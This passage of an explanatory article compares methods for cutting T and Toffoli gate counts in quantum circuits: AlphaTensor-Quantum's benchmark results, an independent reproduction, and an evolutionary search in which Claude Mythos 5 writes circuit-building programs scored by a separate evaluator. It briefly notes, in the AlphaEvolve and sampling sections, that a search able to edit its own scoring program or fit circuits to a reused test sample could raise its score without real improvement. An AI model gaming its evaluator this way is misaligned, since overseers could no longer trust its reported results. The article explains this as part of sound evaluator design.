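To add variety, the program applies one of 50,000 random changes of basis to the tensor before each game. In the circuit, a change of basis is a set of CNOTs around the block, so it adds no T gates. A list that solves the transformed problem can be converted directly into one that solves the original, and the conversion preserves gadgets.

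A typical experiment used 3,600 actors, each on its own TPU, Google's chip for machine learning. Experiments on the standard benchmark circuits used twice as many. The network trained on a TPU with 256 cores for about a million steps, though the number varied from 80,000 to three million.

### Wins and losses on the standard benchmarks

Ruiz and colleagues tested AlphaTensor-Quantum on 35 circuits, most of them from a collection commonly used in research on T-count reduction. Twenty-eight of the circuits still fit within 60 qubits after ancillas replaced their Hadamard gates. Without gadgets, AlphaTensor-Quantum beat the best earlier T-count on 17 of these 28 and matched it on the other 11. Eight of the 17 are finite-field multipliers, where the savings are mostly large. On the other nine, it saved between one and four T gates.

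The remaining seven circuits were too big, so the researchers cut them into blocks of fewer than 60 qubits and optimized each block separately. AlphaTensor-Quantum did better on two of these circuits, tied on one and did worse on four. The table shows some circuits from each group. The last two columns take gadgets into account, counting each Toffoli as two T gates.

| Circuit | Qubits, original and compiled | Best earlier, no gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum, no gadgets | Original circuit, with gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum, with gadgets |
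|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GF(2¹⁰) multiplier | 30, 30 | 350 | 196 | 200 | 92 |
| Barenco Toffoli 10 | 19, 50 | 84 | 83 | 64 | 32 |
| Hamming 15, low | 17, 42 | 75 | 73 | 46 | 34 |
| QFT 4 | 5, 43 | 55 | 53 | 59 | 44 |
| Modular adder 1024 | 28, ten blocks | 798 | 762 | 570 | 500 |
| Adder, 8 bits | 24, two blocks | 129 | 139 | 114 | 94 |
| QCLA adder, 10 bits | 36, two blocks | 116 | 135 | 68 | 94 |
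| QCLA modular adder, 7 bits | 26, two blocks | 165 | 199 | 118 | 122 |
| Grover 5 | 9, two blocks | 44 | 152 | 96 | 66 |

The 44 T gates reported for Grover 5 probably belong to a different circuit from the one AlphaTensor-Quantum optimized. The figure comes from work on TODD, whose original paper, *An Efficient Quantum Compiler that reduces T count* (2017), lists a Grover 5 with only 52 T gates before any optimization. The version in AlphaTensor-Quantum's benchmark contains 48 Toffolis and still has 166 T gates after merging. On this larger version, TODD reached 144 and FastTODD 143 in Vandaele's comparison. AlphaTensor-Quantum's result is nine T gates higher than FastTODD's, whereas the gap to the 44 figure is 108.

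The 8-bit adder, where AlphaTensor-Quantum did worse than an earlier program, is more informative. AlphaTensor-Quantum optimized the adder as two blocks, using 48 and 91 T gates where the conventional methods needed 50 and 95. Its total of 139 was still higher than the earlier program's 129, because that program optimized the whole adder at once, and splitting the circuit added more T gates than the better search saved.

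With gadgets, AlphaTensor-Quantum improved on the original circuit in 33 of the 35 cases. The exceptions are the two QCLA circuits. For the 10-bit QCLA adder, AlphaTensor-Quantum's solution contains 28 Toffolis, compared with 34 in the original, but it also contains 28 single T gates and five CS gates that the original doesn't have.

Those leftovers also appear to result from the splitting. The algebraic search by Khoruzhii and colleagues works on each circuit as a whole, and its solution for the same adder uses only 24 Toffolis. AlphaTensor-Quantum counts each Toffoli as two T gates, which gives this solution a total of 48, compared with AlphaTensor-Quantum's 94. The totals are 54 against 94 for the 8-bit adder and 256 against 500 for the modular adder. On these three circuits, a method that needs much less computation has since cut AlphaTensor-Quantum's figures by more than 40 per cent.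 On the other four split circuits, the cut is between 15 and 39 per cent.

For the smallest circuits, with at most 20 T gates, Ruiz and colleagues used an automated theorem prover to confirm that no shorter list of vectors exists for the given tensor. One of these circuits, Mod 5₄, starts with four Toffolis and reduces to one, so its shortest game is the seven-move game for CCZ in another basis. The proofs don't rule out a better circuit with a different tensor, for example because its Hadamards are in other places.

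### Multiplication in finite fields

The most striking results are for multiplication in the finite fields GF(2ᵐ), whose elements are strings of m bits. The schoolbook method multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, which takes m² Toffoli gates. For m = 10, AlphaTensor-Quantum reduced the count from 100 to 46.

Ruiz and colleagues compare this with Karatsuba's method, the classical algorithm from 1962 on which Vandaele modelled his better multiplier. With each number split into a high half and a low half, it needs three half-size products instead of four, because in these fields, where adding a term twice cancels it,

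$$a_Hb_L+a_Lb_H=(a_H+a_L)(b_H+b_L)+a_Hb_H+a_Lb_L$$

The two products at the end of the formula are needed anyway, so the only new one is the product of the sums. Splitting each half again in the same way makes the number of Toffolis grow roughly as m^1.58 instead of m², so doubling the length of the numbers triples the number of Toffolis instead of quadrupling it.

The table gives Toffoli counts for AlphaTensor-Quantum and several alternatives. The recursive construction is Vandaele's multiplier, and the algebraic search is by Khoruzhii and colleagues. The last column combines the best results from any source, including mathematicians' constructions from 2009.

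| m | Schoolbook | AlphaTensor-Quantum | Recursive construction | Algebraic search | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| 6 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| 7 | 49 | 22 | 23 | 22 | 22 |
| 8 | 64 | 29 | 27 | 26 | 24 |
| 9 | 81 | 35 | 38 | 32 | 30 |
| 10 | 100 | 46 | 42 | 39 | 33 |

Up to m = 5, AlphaTensor-Quantum's counts equal a proven lower bound for classical circuits, so they are probably optimal. The counts also grow most like those of Karatsuba's method at small sizes. They exactly triple from 2 to 4 bits, then grow by a factor of 3.2 from 4 to 8 bits and 3.5 from 5 to 10 bits. Nine small sizes can't establish a growth rate, but the last few suggest that the search was getting further from the optimum as the tensors got bigger.

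This result also depended on some human help, because the multipliers were so hard for the standard program that the researchers used a special version of the game for them. Whenever the player chooses three independent vectors in a row, this version automatically adds the other four that complete a Toffoli. That makes the search far smaller, but it assumes that a good multiplier consists of Toffolis.

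*Space-efficient quantum multiplication of polynomials for binary finite fields* (2019) described a circuit for this task with Karatsuba's growth rate and no ancillas, so Ruiz and colleagues were mistaken when they wrote that the literature contained no quantum circuits for it with fewer than quadratically many Toffolis. AlphaTensor-Quantum rediscovered a known kind of saving, but it started from a schoolbook circuit, without any hint that splitting the numbers would help. Vandaele regards this ability to arrive at a radically different circuit as the main strength of the approach.

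AlphaTensor-Quantum's rediscovery is a list of vectors, which is less useful than a general method because the search has to be repeated for every field. Its results stop at m = 10. Vandaele's recursion works for any size and gives 19,683 Toffolis for m = 512, compared with 262,144 for the schoolbook method. Vandaele (2025), in *Quantum binary field multiplication with subquadratic Toffoli gate count*, then added a variant whose depth grows only in proportion to m, but it needs a number of ancillas proportional to m log m.

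The T-counts without gadgets could also be improved. AlphaTensor-Quantum's multipliers have 104 T gates for m = 7 and 196 for m = 10. Vandaele points out that an even count means T gates can still be removed, because one of his theorems implies that FastTODD can always shorten a list of even length. Khoruzhii and colleagues have since reached 101 and 185 by automated search, and 173 for m = 10 when they started from the mathematicians' construction.

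### Adders and chemistry circuits

For addition, the benchmark was Gidney's adder, a famous human design that uses half as many Toffolis as Cuccaro's adder from more than a decade earlier. Ruiz and colleagues gave AlphaTensor-Quantum Cuccaro's adders for 3 to 10 bits, with every Toffoli written out as seven T gates. The program also halved the number of Toffolis, matching Gidney's adder.

The smallest case of this saving is the benchmark circuit NC Toffoli 3, which flips a target when three qubits hold 1. Its first Toffoli stores the AND of a and b in an ancilla s, and its third clears s. The Hadamards in the Toffolis on s prevent the first and third gates from merging directly. When the preparation replaces these Hadamards with ancillas, the two gates become CCZ gates on a and b with different third qubits, s and s′. All the gates in the block now commute, and abs + abs′ = ab(s + s′), so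 one CCZ gate replaces both and the circuit needs two Toffolis instead of three.

Gidney's technique saves the same gate by measuring the ancilla. Ruiz and colleagues stress that their program had no information about measurement-based uncomputation. That is true of the game, but the preparation had already introduced the measurement, since it adds one for every Hadamard it removes. The search's contribution was to merge gates with shared controls, across a whole adder and without instructions.

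The program also matched the best human designs in three other families of circuits:

- Hamming weight phasing, which applies the same small rotation to many qubits by first counting how many of them hold 1.
- Unary iteration, which uses a binary index to select one of up to 32 operations.
- Parts of a chemistry simulation designed for FeMoco, the cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms with which the enzyme nitrogenase converts nitrogen from the air.

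The chemistry circuits were small pieces of the full simulation, with up to 10 spin-orbitals (the states electrons can occupy) and up to 10 bits of precision for each rotation. In all three families, the researchers removed the measurement-based uncomputation from the human design before running the program to reduce the T-count. Each time, the program got back to the human design's T-count but not below it.

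Ruiz and colleagues suggest that when such different methods arrive at the same number, it may be optimal. Khoruzhii and colleagues' results support this to some extent. Their search matched AlphaTensor-Quantum's Toffoli counts on each of 35 circuits for addition, phasing, unary iteration and chemistry from the same study, and a version that used far more compute did not improve them. But the smaller search took less than a minute per circuit on an ordinary processor. These circuits therefore provide little evidence about whether a neural network is necessary, even if the counts are optimal.

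### Limits on size, time and what the game counts

The largest circuit that AlphaTensor-Quantum handled without splitting it was a unary iteration circuit with 72 qubits after compilation. The limit for the standard benchmarks was 60 qubits. The computation for each step of the game grows roughly with the cube of the number of qubits, and the total time grows in proportion to the number of steps. Training on the 72-qubit circuit ran at about two steps per second, so a million steps would take almost six days. The Cuccaro adders took around eight hours. Ruiz and colleagues argue that these times are acceptable because each circuit only has to be optimized once, and anyone can then reuse it.

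The limit applies to compiled circuits, and compilation can make a small circuit much larger. QFT 4 has five qubits, but its 38 internal Hadamards each add an ancilla, so the compiled circuit has 43. AlphaTensor-Quantum lowers its T-count with gadgets from 59 to 44. Whether this is a net improvement depends on how much the 38 extra qubits matter, which the rewards do not take into account. The finite-field multipliers do not need these ancillas because they have no internal Hadamards.

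The rewards don't count Clifford gates either. For 25 of the benchmark circuits, Khoruzhii and colleagues counted 52,391 CNOTs in the blocks based on AlphaTensor-Quantum's solutions. Their own blocks, which have at most as many Toffolis, need 17,256. Only they optimized the CNOT count, so the gap shows how many CNOTs can be removed by targeting them, not a weakness in AlphaTensor-Quantum's search. Ruiz and colleagues note that a different reward could take such gate counts into account.

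Checking the answers is easy by comparison. If a game ends with an empty board, the vectors must add up to the original tensor, and the researchers recomputed that sum for every solution. They also checked the preparation steps with a separate program that can prove two circuits equal, when it could finish within several hours. However, they did not turn the winning lists back into complete circuits. Their software also treated every measurement from the Hadamard replacement as 0 and left out the corrections for a result of 1. Those corrections are Clifford gates, so they don't affect the T-count, but anyone running the circuit has to add them.

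### The independent test

Zen and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, tried to reproduce the results with the reduced public version of the program. DeepMind had not released AlphaZero or AlphaTensor, so that version uses a different program for the tree search. The public version came with the tensors for three small circuits: Mod 5₄, NC Toffoli 3 and Barenco Toffoli 3.

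Without gadgets, the test reproduced all three published T-counts. With gadgets, at the settings supplied with the code, it reproduced one:

| Circuit | Published, no gadgets | Reproduced, no gadgets | Published, with gadgets | Reproduced, with gadgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mod 5₄ | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| NC Toffoli 3 | 13 | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Barenco Toffoli 3 | 13 | 13 | 4 | 12 |

A count of 12 is only one below the result without gadgets, so the program had hardly learned to use them. The supplied settings used 80 simulations before each move instead of the original 800, and 128 examples in each training batch instead of 2,048. When Zen and colleagues doubled both numbers, the counts fell to 8 for NC Toffoli 3 and 10 for Barenco Toffoli 3. They expect further tuning to recover the published counts of 4. They couldn't try the original settings, which needed more memory than their graphics processor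 had.

Another difference was that DeepMind had trained one network on a whole family of related circuits, while Zen and colleagues had only one member of the Barenco family. Training on all three available circuits together didn't help, and the two counts stayed at 12. The failure to reproduce the 4s is therefore weak evidence against the published results, which anyone can verify from the lists of vectors that DeepMind released. It is better evidence that the discount for gadgets makes the game hard to learn without a lot of computation. The original experiments took about ten times as many training steps and used over 3,600 TPUs.

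Zen and colleagues then tested whether the program needed new training for each application. They trained a general agent on 100,000 random circuits with 5 to 8 qubits and tested it on 1,000 new circuits of each size. As a baseline, they optimized the same circuits with PyZX followed by TODD. Across all sizes, the agent found a lower T-count than the baseline on more than 45 per cent of the circuits. Its average T-count was also lower than that of agents trained on a single size, regardless of the kind of training.

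The advantage disappeared as the circuits grew. At 5 and 6 qubits, the agents beat the baseline on average. At 7, only those trained on both synthetic examples and play still did so. At 8 qubits, which is still a very small circuit, every agent was worse than the baseline on average, with a lower T-count on only about 23 per cent of circuits. The comparison favoured the agents, because TODD gets no discount for gadgets. Zen and colleagues, who did no tuning, think more training and better settings would help.

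The general agent needs about 20 seconds for a new circuit, compared with minutes to hours for training from scratch. PyZX and TODD take around 0.06 seconds for a random circuit with 15 qubits.

Zen and colleagues gave the three circuits from the reproduction test to general agents that had never trained on them. Unexpectedly, the agent trained only on synthetic examples found all six published counts, including the 4s that direct training had missed. Agents trained partly or entirely on random circuits got between 12 and 15 on NC Toffoli 3 and Barenco Toffoli 3 with gadgets, probably because the synthetic examples contain planted Toffoli patterns, which rarely appear in random circuits. If so, the most useful training for these circuits was seeing many examples of the pattern that human designers already knew to look for.

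## The search loop in which Claude Mythos 5 designed circuits

Gu and colleagues had a general language model, Claude Mythos 5, write programs that build whole circuits, whereas AlphaTensor-Quantum needed a separately trained network for each application. A separate program, the evaluator, checked and scored each circuit, and the model used the result to try again. The researchers call this an evolutionary framework because it keeps the better designs and uses them as starting points for new ones.

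### Evolving programs with a language model

The approach goes back to FunSearch, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. FunSearch pairs a language model with an evaluator and keeps a store of programs. In each round, the model receives a few earlier programs and writes a new one. The evaluator runs and scores it, and programs that score well go into the store as examples for later rounds. A program based on a false idea gets a low score or none, so the model's wrong guesses don't spoil the result. The model does not change during the search, so all the progress is in the stored programs, whereas AlphaTensor-Quantum improves by training its network.

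AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, uses the company's Gemini models to apply the same cycle to larger pieces of code. qBraid, a quantum software company, used it to look for better ways to encode molecules for simulation with protection against errors. The search started from a short Python function that worked but was inefficient, and it evaluated nearly 1,500 candidate programs. For each one, the evaluator used an exact checking program to recalculate the code distance, the number of errors it takes to corrupt the encoded data undetected. The model could not edit the checking program, which matters because a search that could edit its own scoring program might raise the score without improving the encoding.

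OpenEvolve is an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve. The conference abstract *AI-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Autonomous Quantum Algorithm Discovery* describes a version connected to a fast circuit simulator. The developers of that version used it to find compact circuits for simulating how a physical system changes over time.

### A nine-qubit search from 2025

The first uses of these methods on quantum circuits were small. Cao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum State Preparation via Large-Language-Model-Driven Evolution*, used FunSearch to design circuits that put qubits into a particular state. One target was the lowest-energy state of a chain of nine interacting spins, with one qubit for each spin. The circuits contained rotations with adjustable angles, and the search went through these steps:

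1. The language model, an open model with 32 billion parameters, wrote a program for a new arrangement of gates.
2. An ordinary optimizer adjusted the angles to bring the energy as low as possible.
3. The evaluator gave the arrangement a score that weighed its energy against its complexity.
4. The best arrangements became the examples from which the model wrote new ones.

To keep the search from settling too early on one idea, the framework divided the programs into groups called islands, which evolved separately. Periodically, it cleared the lowest-scoring islands and restarted them with programs from the best ones.

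Within 100 hours on a single graphics processor, the search found a circuit with eight layers of gates and four adjustable angles. Its fidelity was 0.982, where 1 is an exact match with the target state, and its energy was within 0.3 per cent of the correct value. A circuit from an earlier study needed around 20 layers and 20 angles for a similar fidelity. Another automated search reached a smaller energy error on eight qubits, but with about 30 angles.

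The four-angle circuit follows a regular pattern, so Cao and colleagues could extend it to longer chains. They worked out how the best angles change with chain length and used that trend to set the angles for up to 35 qubits. The energy error stayed below 0.5 per cent. This is an early example of why it helps to search for a program instead of a list of gates, since a program can describe a whole family of circuits.

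Other groups have used language models for narrower tasks. Macarone-Palmieri and Lo Franco (2026), in *Quantum circuit generation via test-time learning with large language models*, had the model edit a gate list of fixed length, while a simulator measured how strongly the qubits were entangled in the resulting state. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization* (2026) uses the model to write small programs that tune a relative of TODD, rather than to write circuits, usually with a separate evolutionary run for each circuit.

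This tuning lowered FastTODD's T-count from 119 to 117 for the 8-bit adder, from 137 to 135 for the medium Hamming circuit and from 639 to 631 for the large one. The count stayed the same on ten other standard circuits, including Grover 5. The three savings are below 2 per cent, and Khoruzhii and colleagues had already reached 117 for the adder without a language model. Tuning an exact optimizer therefore gained little on these circuits, but a language model might save a different amount if it were free to change the design itself.

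### From a specification to a program that builds the circuit

Gu and colleagues gave the model that freedom. They note that recent reductions in the resources for quantum arithmetic came from jointly changing the arithmetic method, how the circuit represents its data and how it makes the calculation reversible. A program that swaps small groups of gates is unlikely to make such a coordinated change.

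According to Anthropic, Claude received a plain-language specification for each of the eight tasks. Claude started from an empty program, while qBraid's search started from a working one. OpenEvolve ran the search in rounds, each with a fresh Claude session. In a session, Claude could run code, query an ordinary program that computes the correct answer, and hand parts of the work to subagents (further sessions of the model).

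Claude could run experiments and calculations within a round before submitting anything. For instance, *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами* (Antipov, 2026) reports that, while designing a decoder for an optimization algorithm, Claude ran 403 million simulations to find out how much memory the circuit would actually need. In FunSearch, the model only writes a program, and the evaluator runs the experiment.

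At the end of each round, the evaluator returned error messages and a score. According to 林, the search followed several approaches at the same time and kept useful candidates for later rounds. Keeping only the best design would have made it hard to change methods, because the first draft of a circuit built on a new method usually scores worse than a polished circuit built on the old one and would have been discarded before it could be improved.

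Claude submitted a Python program that generates the circuit's gates. This makes very large circuits manageable, because a loop of a few lines can place a Toffoli gate for every bit of a 256-bit number, and a change to one of those lines changes all 256 gates. One of Claude's circuits for adding points on an elliptic curve has about 4 million Toffoli gates and a peak of 935 qubits. Building it in AlphaTensor-Quantum's game, at seven moves per Toffoli, would take about 28 million moves on a tensor with more than 800 million entries. The largest circuit that AlphaTensor-Quantum optimized without splitting it has 72 qubits and a tensor with about 373,000 entries.

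The disadvantage of this freedom is that the method, unlike exact rewriting and AlphaTensor-Quantum's game, doesn't guarantee a correct circuit, so the loop is only as reliable as its evaluator.

### Following one bit string and a sign

The tasks involve evaluating ordinary functions, such as arithmetic and decoding, so an ordinary program can calculate the correct answer for any single input. The evaluator finds out what the quantum circuit does with the same input by tracking a string of bits and a plus or minus sign through each sampled run, as 林 explains. This works because the circuits use only a restricted set of gates, as they did in the contest that Long and colleagues studied.

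CNOT and Toffoli gates change only the string, and controlled-Z changes only the sign. The Hadamard gate is harder to follow because it produces two strings, but in measurement-based uncomputation a measurement comes straight after it. If the ancilla holds the bit s, the Hadamard gate produces

$$H|s\rangle=\frac{|0\rangle+(-1)^s|1\rangle}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The measurement then selects one of the two terms, each with probability one half. The sign flips only if s and the result are both 1. A simulator can pick the result at random, update the sign and continue with a single string.

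A circuit with 935 qubits therefore needs 935 bits and a sign, which fit into 117 bytes. The running time grows in proportion to the number of gates. An ordinary processor can also process 64 inputs at once by giving each one a bit of a 64-bit machine word. On a circuit with 4 million Toffolis, 100,000 trials would then take about 6 billion steps for the Toffoli gates, which one computer can manage.

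At the end of each trial, the evaluator checks the output, the phase and the ancillas. The small circuit that flips t when a, b and c all hold 1 shows why all three checks are needed. The table lists three faulty versions of it alongside the two-Toffoli version, which stores a AND b in an ancilla s and clears s by measurement. The last column assumes that a, b, c and the measurement result are random.

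| Version | Toffolis | What goes wrong | Check that fails | Share of trials that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct circuit | 2 | Nothing | None | 0 |
| CNOT from s to t replaces the second Toffoli | 1 | t flips even if c is 0 | Output | 1 in 8 |
| No controlled-Z after the measurement | 2 | The sign is wrong if a and b are 1 and the result is 1 | Phase | 1 in 8 |
| No clearing of s | 2 | s still holds 1 if a and b are 1 | Ancillas | 1 in 4 |

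The last two circuits always give the right value for t, so both would pass a test that checked only the answers. But each would disturb the interference that quantum algorithms depend on.

The restriction on gates also limits what the search can find. A sign can't represent the eighth of a turn that a T gate makes, and a Hadamard gate without a measurement leaves two strings to follow instead of one. After 40 such Hadamard gates on different qubits, there could be about a trillion strings. Some known arithmetic circuits use these operations, such as adders that first apply a quantum Fourier transform to one of the numbers. A search with this evaluator couldn't include them, no matter how few Toffoli gates they need.

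### What the score rewards

The score for a circuit that passes the checks is its Toffoli count multiplied by its peak qubit count. The number of Toffolis that one qubit is worth therefore depends on the circuit. For the point-addition circuit with 4,006,673 Toffolis and 935 qubits, removing one qubit improves the score about as much as removing 4,285 Toffolis. A design that uses 10 per cent more qubits has to use over 9 per cent fewer Toffolis to improve the score.

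AlphaTensor-Quantum's reward has no such penalty for qubits. On QFT 4, the system saved 15 T gates but added 38 qubits. If all the qubits were in use at once, the product of T gates and qubits would rise from 295 to 1,892. A search scored like Claude's would have rejected that circuit unless it also found a way to reuse the ancillas.

The choice of score is a judgement by the researchers. According to 林, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the right score depends on the hardware and the application. The score can also steer the search towards circuits with few qubits or circuits with few gates, because it multiplies the two counts and so values halving either one equally.

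### What 20 failures in 100,000 trials allow

The evaluator tests large circuits on a random sample of inputs. For point addition on an elliptic curve, the public code draws 100,000 samples and accepts a circuit with at most 20 failures, or 0.02 per cent. A failure in any of the three checks counts.

The pass rule doesn't guarantee that the true failure rate is below 0.02 per cent, because a circuit can be lucky or unlucky in its sample. If the true rate is p, the expected number of failures is λ = 100,000p, and the probability of passing is very close to

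$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=0}^{20}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

This gives the following chances:

| True failure rate | Expected failures | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010% | 10 | 99.8% |
| 0.015% | 15 | 92% |
| 0.020% | 20 | 56% |
| 0.025% | 25 | 19% |
| 0.030% | 30 | 3.5% |
| 0.040% | 40 | 0.04% |

A circuit that passes with exactly 20 failures has a true failure rate below about 0.029 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. With no failures, the limit is 0.003 per cent. These limits don't depend on the number of possible inputs, so the test works as well for 256-bit numbers as for 30-bit ones.

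These figures hold for one circuit and one fresh sample. A search makes many attempts, and each gives a faulty circuit another chance to pass by luck. If the search submitted 20 different circuits, each with a true failure rate of 0.03 per cent, the chance that at least one would pass is about 51 per cent. Larger failure rates are still easy to detect. At 0.05 per cent, a circuit has only about one chance in 800,000 of passing, so even thousands of attempts would hardly change the outcome. Reusing the same sample for every attempt is a greater danger, because the search can adapt a circuit to those inputs, as happened in the contest that Long and colleagues studied. Testing the final circuit on new random inputs removes both problems.

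A low average failure rate can hide a serious fault if the important inputs are rare. Suppose a circuit should flip its target only when 20 control qubits all hold 1. A circuit with no gates would be wrong on only about one input in a million, so it would pass the test, usually without a single failure. But it would be useless in Grover's search algorithm, which uses this kind of controlled flip to mark the item it is looking for, because the algorithm concentrates the amplitude on that one input. Random sampling suits algorithms that spread their amplitude fairly evenly over the inputs.

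Errors also accumulate with repetition. If an algorithm applied a circuit with a failure rate of 0.02 per cent 500 times in a row, and the failures were independent, about 10 per cent of the branches would contain at least one error. Whether that is acceptable depends on the algorithm. Some can run again when the answer is wrong, which is easy to notice if the answer can be tested, as a secret key can.

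The search also saves resources by tolerating some failures. The decoder for which Claude ran its 403 million simulations has too little memory for some rare inputs and fails about once in 10,000 runs, which Antipov says is within the limit for that task. With that many simulations, Claude could estimate this failure rate to within about 1 per cent of its value. AlphaTensor-Quantum and the exact rewriting compilers cannot save resources this way.

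### What people contributed

Anthropic describes Claude as working "largely on its own". Andi Gu led the project as part of the company's STEM Fellows Program, mentored by Alek Kemeny, a quantum physicist at Anthropic. They collaborated with Susanne Yelin of Harvard and Mikhail Lukin, who is affiliated with both Harvard and the quantum computing company QuEra. The researchers chose the tasks, wrote the specifications and built the evaluator. Antipov reports that nobody intervened during the normal cycles of the search, but the researchers sometimes asked Claude to explore more widely. 林 also mentions initial instructions and occasional requests of this kind for point addition, which took about 53 hours.

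Both reports rely on Anthropic's description of the experiment, so they don't independently confirm how little help Claude received. The published code makes it easier to check the circuits than the process that produced them. It includes the task rules, reference functions, candidate circuits and tests. 林 notes that an ordinary computer is enough to start running such simulations. Repeating the whole search would also require access to a model and the computing resources to run it.

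The evaluator is the largest human contribution to the search itself. To build it, the researchers decided which gates a circuit may use, what counts as a correct answer, how often a circuit may fail and how to weigh qubits against Toffolis. Gu and colleagues call the evaluator independent because it is separate from the model that proposes the circuits. But it is still the team's own program, and a pass in the published results means that a circuit met the team's rules for that task. An error in those rules could let through a faulty circuit even if the evaluator applied them correctly.

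The requests to explore more widely are harder to assess. They could be useful without containing any technical idea, because a person who notices that a search has stalled can prevent many hours of minor adjustments to the same design. Anthropic remarks that Claude tended towards familiar approaches, which makes such requests more valuable. Cao and colleagues observed something similar in their much smaller search. Their language model quickly proposed a well-known type of circuit, in which the number of adjustable angles grows with the number of qubits. It took much longer to find the design with only four angles, although the evolutionary loop did so with minimal human intervention.

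## Seven circuits for chemistry, optimization and numerical calculation

Gu and colleagues took their eight tasks from chemistry, optimization, quantum simulation, numerical calculation and number theory. Claude lowered both the Toffoli count and the qubit count on seven of them. Anthropic describes the gains in some cases as "an order of magnitude or more".

One of the seven circuits is a decoder for decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), an optimization algorithm. Its reported Toffoli count fell from 5.1 million to 440,000, a factor of about 12. Another circuit calculates rotation angles for HHL, a quantum algorithm for linear equations, and a third calculates a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve from statistics. Their reported cost products (Toffoli count times qubit count) fell by factors of 32 and 39, respectively. Reducing both Toffolis and qubits by a factor of about six would lower the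 cost product by a factor of about 39.

### Why an optimization algorithm needs a decoder

DQI turns an optimization problem into a decoding problem. Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, describe a version that looks for a polynomial with 70 coefficients over a finite field of 4,096 elements, each stored in 12 bits. At each of 4,095 points, 2,016 of the 4,096 possible values are allowed, and the goal is for the polynomial to take an allowed value at as many points as possible. A random polynomial takes an allowed value at about 49 per cent of the points.

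The algorithm has four steps:

1. The circuit prepares a superposition of error patterns. Each pattern is a list of 4,095 field elements, of which at most 35 are not zero.
2. From each pattern it calculates 70 check values, called the syndrome.
3. It erases the pattern and keeps the syndrome.
4. A quantum Fourier transform turns the superposition of syndromes into a superposition of polynomials, in which good solutions have larger amplitudes. A measurement then returns one polynomial.

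Step 3 uses most of the gates. The circuit can't discard the pattern, for the same reason it can't leave a value in an ancilla, so it has to recompute the pattern from the syndrome, as the decoder of an error-correcting code does. The published design saves qubits by measuring each error value as soon as it has contributed to the syndrome, so a single 12-qubit register serves all 4,095 positions. These measurements leave pattern-dependent minus signs, which the decoder has to remove.

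A single error makes the syndrome a geometric sequence ex, ex², ex³ and so on, where e is the error's value and x identifies its position. In ordinary numbers, a decoder that receives 6, 18, 54 can tell from the ratio that x is 3, and then from the first term that e is 2. Two errors add two such sequences. If the second error has e = 1 and x = 5, the syndrome begins 11, 43, 179, 787, and each term follows from the previous two:

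$$s_{k+2}=8s_{k+1}-15s_k$$

The solutions of x² = 8x − 15 are 3 and 5, the two positions. With 35 errors, the rule has 35 coefficients. The decoder finds the shortest rule that generates the syndrome, tests every position in the corresponding equation, and calculates the error values at the positions that solve it.

### A different algorithm for the same rule

The published decoder finds the rule with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which repeatedly divides one polynomial by another. The number of steps in each division depends on the data, so different branches of the superposition finish at different times. Khattar and colleagues built a complete reference version of this decoder. It uses five small registers to track the polynomials' lengths and runs for 222 rounds, each with gates for every place where a polynomial might end. In total, it uses 5,725,461 Toffolis and 1,893 qubits, 840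 of which hold the syndrome.

According to Antipov, Claude replaced Euclid's algorithm with the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, which reads the syndrome one value at a time and maintains a rule that fits all the values so far. In the example above, the simplest rule after 11 and 43 is to multiply by 43/11, which predicts 168.1 as the next value. The actual value is 179, so the algorithm makes the rule longer and uses the difference to correct it. It performs the same kind of step for each value, so 70 values always take 70 rounds. Both are textbook algorithms that find the same rule, and an ordinary computer can run either efficiently. In a quantum circuit, Berlekamp–Massey avoids the machinery that keeps the branches together because its steps are regular.

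If the 440,000 Toffolis cover the complete decoder, this change can't explain the whole reduction, and Claude must also have redesigned the stage after the rule is found. In the reference version, that stage uses 351 Toffolis at each of the 4,095 positions, mainly to calculate a reciprocal in the finite field. At most 35 positions contain an error, but the circuit can't branch, so it calculates a reciprocal at every position. This takes 1.44 million Toffolis, over three times Claude's total.

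The figure's scope is not entirely clear. Antipov mentions further changes after the switch of algorithms and says that the twelvefold reduction applies to the most resource-intensive part of the decoder. But the baseline of 5.1 million is close to the 5.2 million Toffolis that Khattar and colleagues give for the whole published decoder.

The decoder's qubit count also fell, so its cost product must have fallen by a larger factor than its Toffoli count. The additional gain is limited because the syndrome alone takes up 840 qubits. If the baseline had about as many qubits as the reference version, the qubit count could have fallen by at most a factor of 2.25, and the cost product by at most a factor of 26.

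### Leaving out memory for rare inputs

The decoder fails about 1 time in 10,000 because Claude limited its memory. It sometimes produces an exceptional intermediate value that it has to store. Reserving space for every possible exception would take hundreds of qubits, but Claude's simulations showed that space for one value is almost always enough, so the circuit reserves only 19 qubits.

A simple model in which an exception occurs whenever a particular 12-bit quantity is zero gives a similar failure rate. The chance of that is 1 in 4,096 in each of the 70 rounds, so about 1.7 per cent of runs would have at least one exception, and about 1 in 7,000 would have two or more. Nineteen qubits would be just enough to store one 12-bit value and the 7-bit number of the round it came from, although Claude's circuit may use them differently.

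The older decoder handles every pattern of up to 35 errors, so the two designs are not quite equivalent. Khattar and colleagues show how to bound the effect of this difference. If the decoder fails with probability ε on an error pattern drawn from DQI's distribution, the failures can change the probability of any final result by at most 2√ε. The square root appears because the errors affect amplitudes, whose squares are probabilities.

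For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the limit is 0.02. If a perfect decoder gave an acceptable polynomial in half of all runs, the imperfect one would do so in at least 48 per cent. An ordinary computer can count how many points each polynomial gets right, so the user can rerun the algorithm after a failure. Reaching the same overall chance of success takes at most about 6 per cent more runs. Even counting these extra runs, the decoder needs almost 11 times fewer Toffolis than the baseline. These figures assume that Claude's failure rate was measured on the error patterns that occur in DQI.

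### Rotation angles for linear equations

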